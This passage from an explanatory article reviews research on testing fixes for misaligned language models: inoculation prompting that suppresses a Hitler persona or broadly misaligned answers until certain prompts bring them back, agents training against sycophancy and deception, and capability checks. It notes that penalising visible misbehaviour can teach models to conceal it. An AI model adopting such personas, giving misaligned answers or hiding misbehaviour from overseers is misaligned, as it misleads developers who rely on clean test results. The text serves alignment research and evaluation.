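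The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When prompted in the format used for those 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly always prevented this, but repeating the prompt after training raised the rate to close to 100%. In some runs, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought it back.

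Two changes to the training made the inoculation prompt less likely to bring out misaligned answers afterwards. The researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When another model had written those wrong answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to other questions were misaligned if the inoculation prompt was repeated after training. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and the harmless variants of the prompt had no effect. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, training on the written reasoning behind each answer as well as the answer cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

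These conditions are closer to the reinforcement learning in which Anthropic found that inoculation reduced broad misbehaviour by 75–90%. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning themselves, and their experiments were small. They think all these methods may still be worth using because the methods lower the overall rate of misbehaviour, provided developers don't take a clean result on standard questions as proof that the fault has gone.

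### What a fair comparison needs

Developers first need to test a fix in situations they didn't use to make it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. The agents could see their scores on three to five tests per fault. The researchers then checked the methods with another test that the agents never saw, and with simulated conversations of up to five turns. The best methods passed, but when an agent had only one test to improve on, its gains didn't carry over.

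A developer can also leave whole subjects out of training and test on them. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. It did better on 44 of 53 tests than a model with the same starting point and amount of training. When they removed health and science from the examples of those traits, the model still improved on health questions. This is good evidence that the effect is broad, but their summary gives no general capability scores.

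The comparison also needs prompts that resemble the original faulty data in subject, format and wording, because few people testing unseen situations would have thought to ask the fishing questions. Outsiders usually can't write these prompts, since they don't have the data. Even developers may struggle, because a prompt's wording is an imperfect guide to its effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if they produced activations close to those during training. Similarity of activations predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning, though only for two behaviours in one family of models.

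Developers should keep some of these tests out of training altogether, because penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to conceal them.

The last requirement is to test capability on the model that passed the behaviour tests, with the same weights, prompts and filters. Chen and colleagues did this with tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's interval. This rule can miss moderate losses. On a test of 400 questions where the original model scores 60%, each interval extends about 4.8 points either way, so a method could lower the score by nine points and still pass. Using more questions and comparing the two models' answers to each one would make smaller losses detectable.

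The capability tests should also include useful tasks close to the behaviour the developer wants to stop. De la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge that their mixed training might have preserved general reasoning but weakened reasoning on subjects related to the new behaviour, and they didn't test those subjects. For the pharmacy, that would mean asking about other painkillers and other blood-pressure drugs as well as opening hours.
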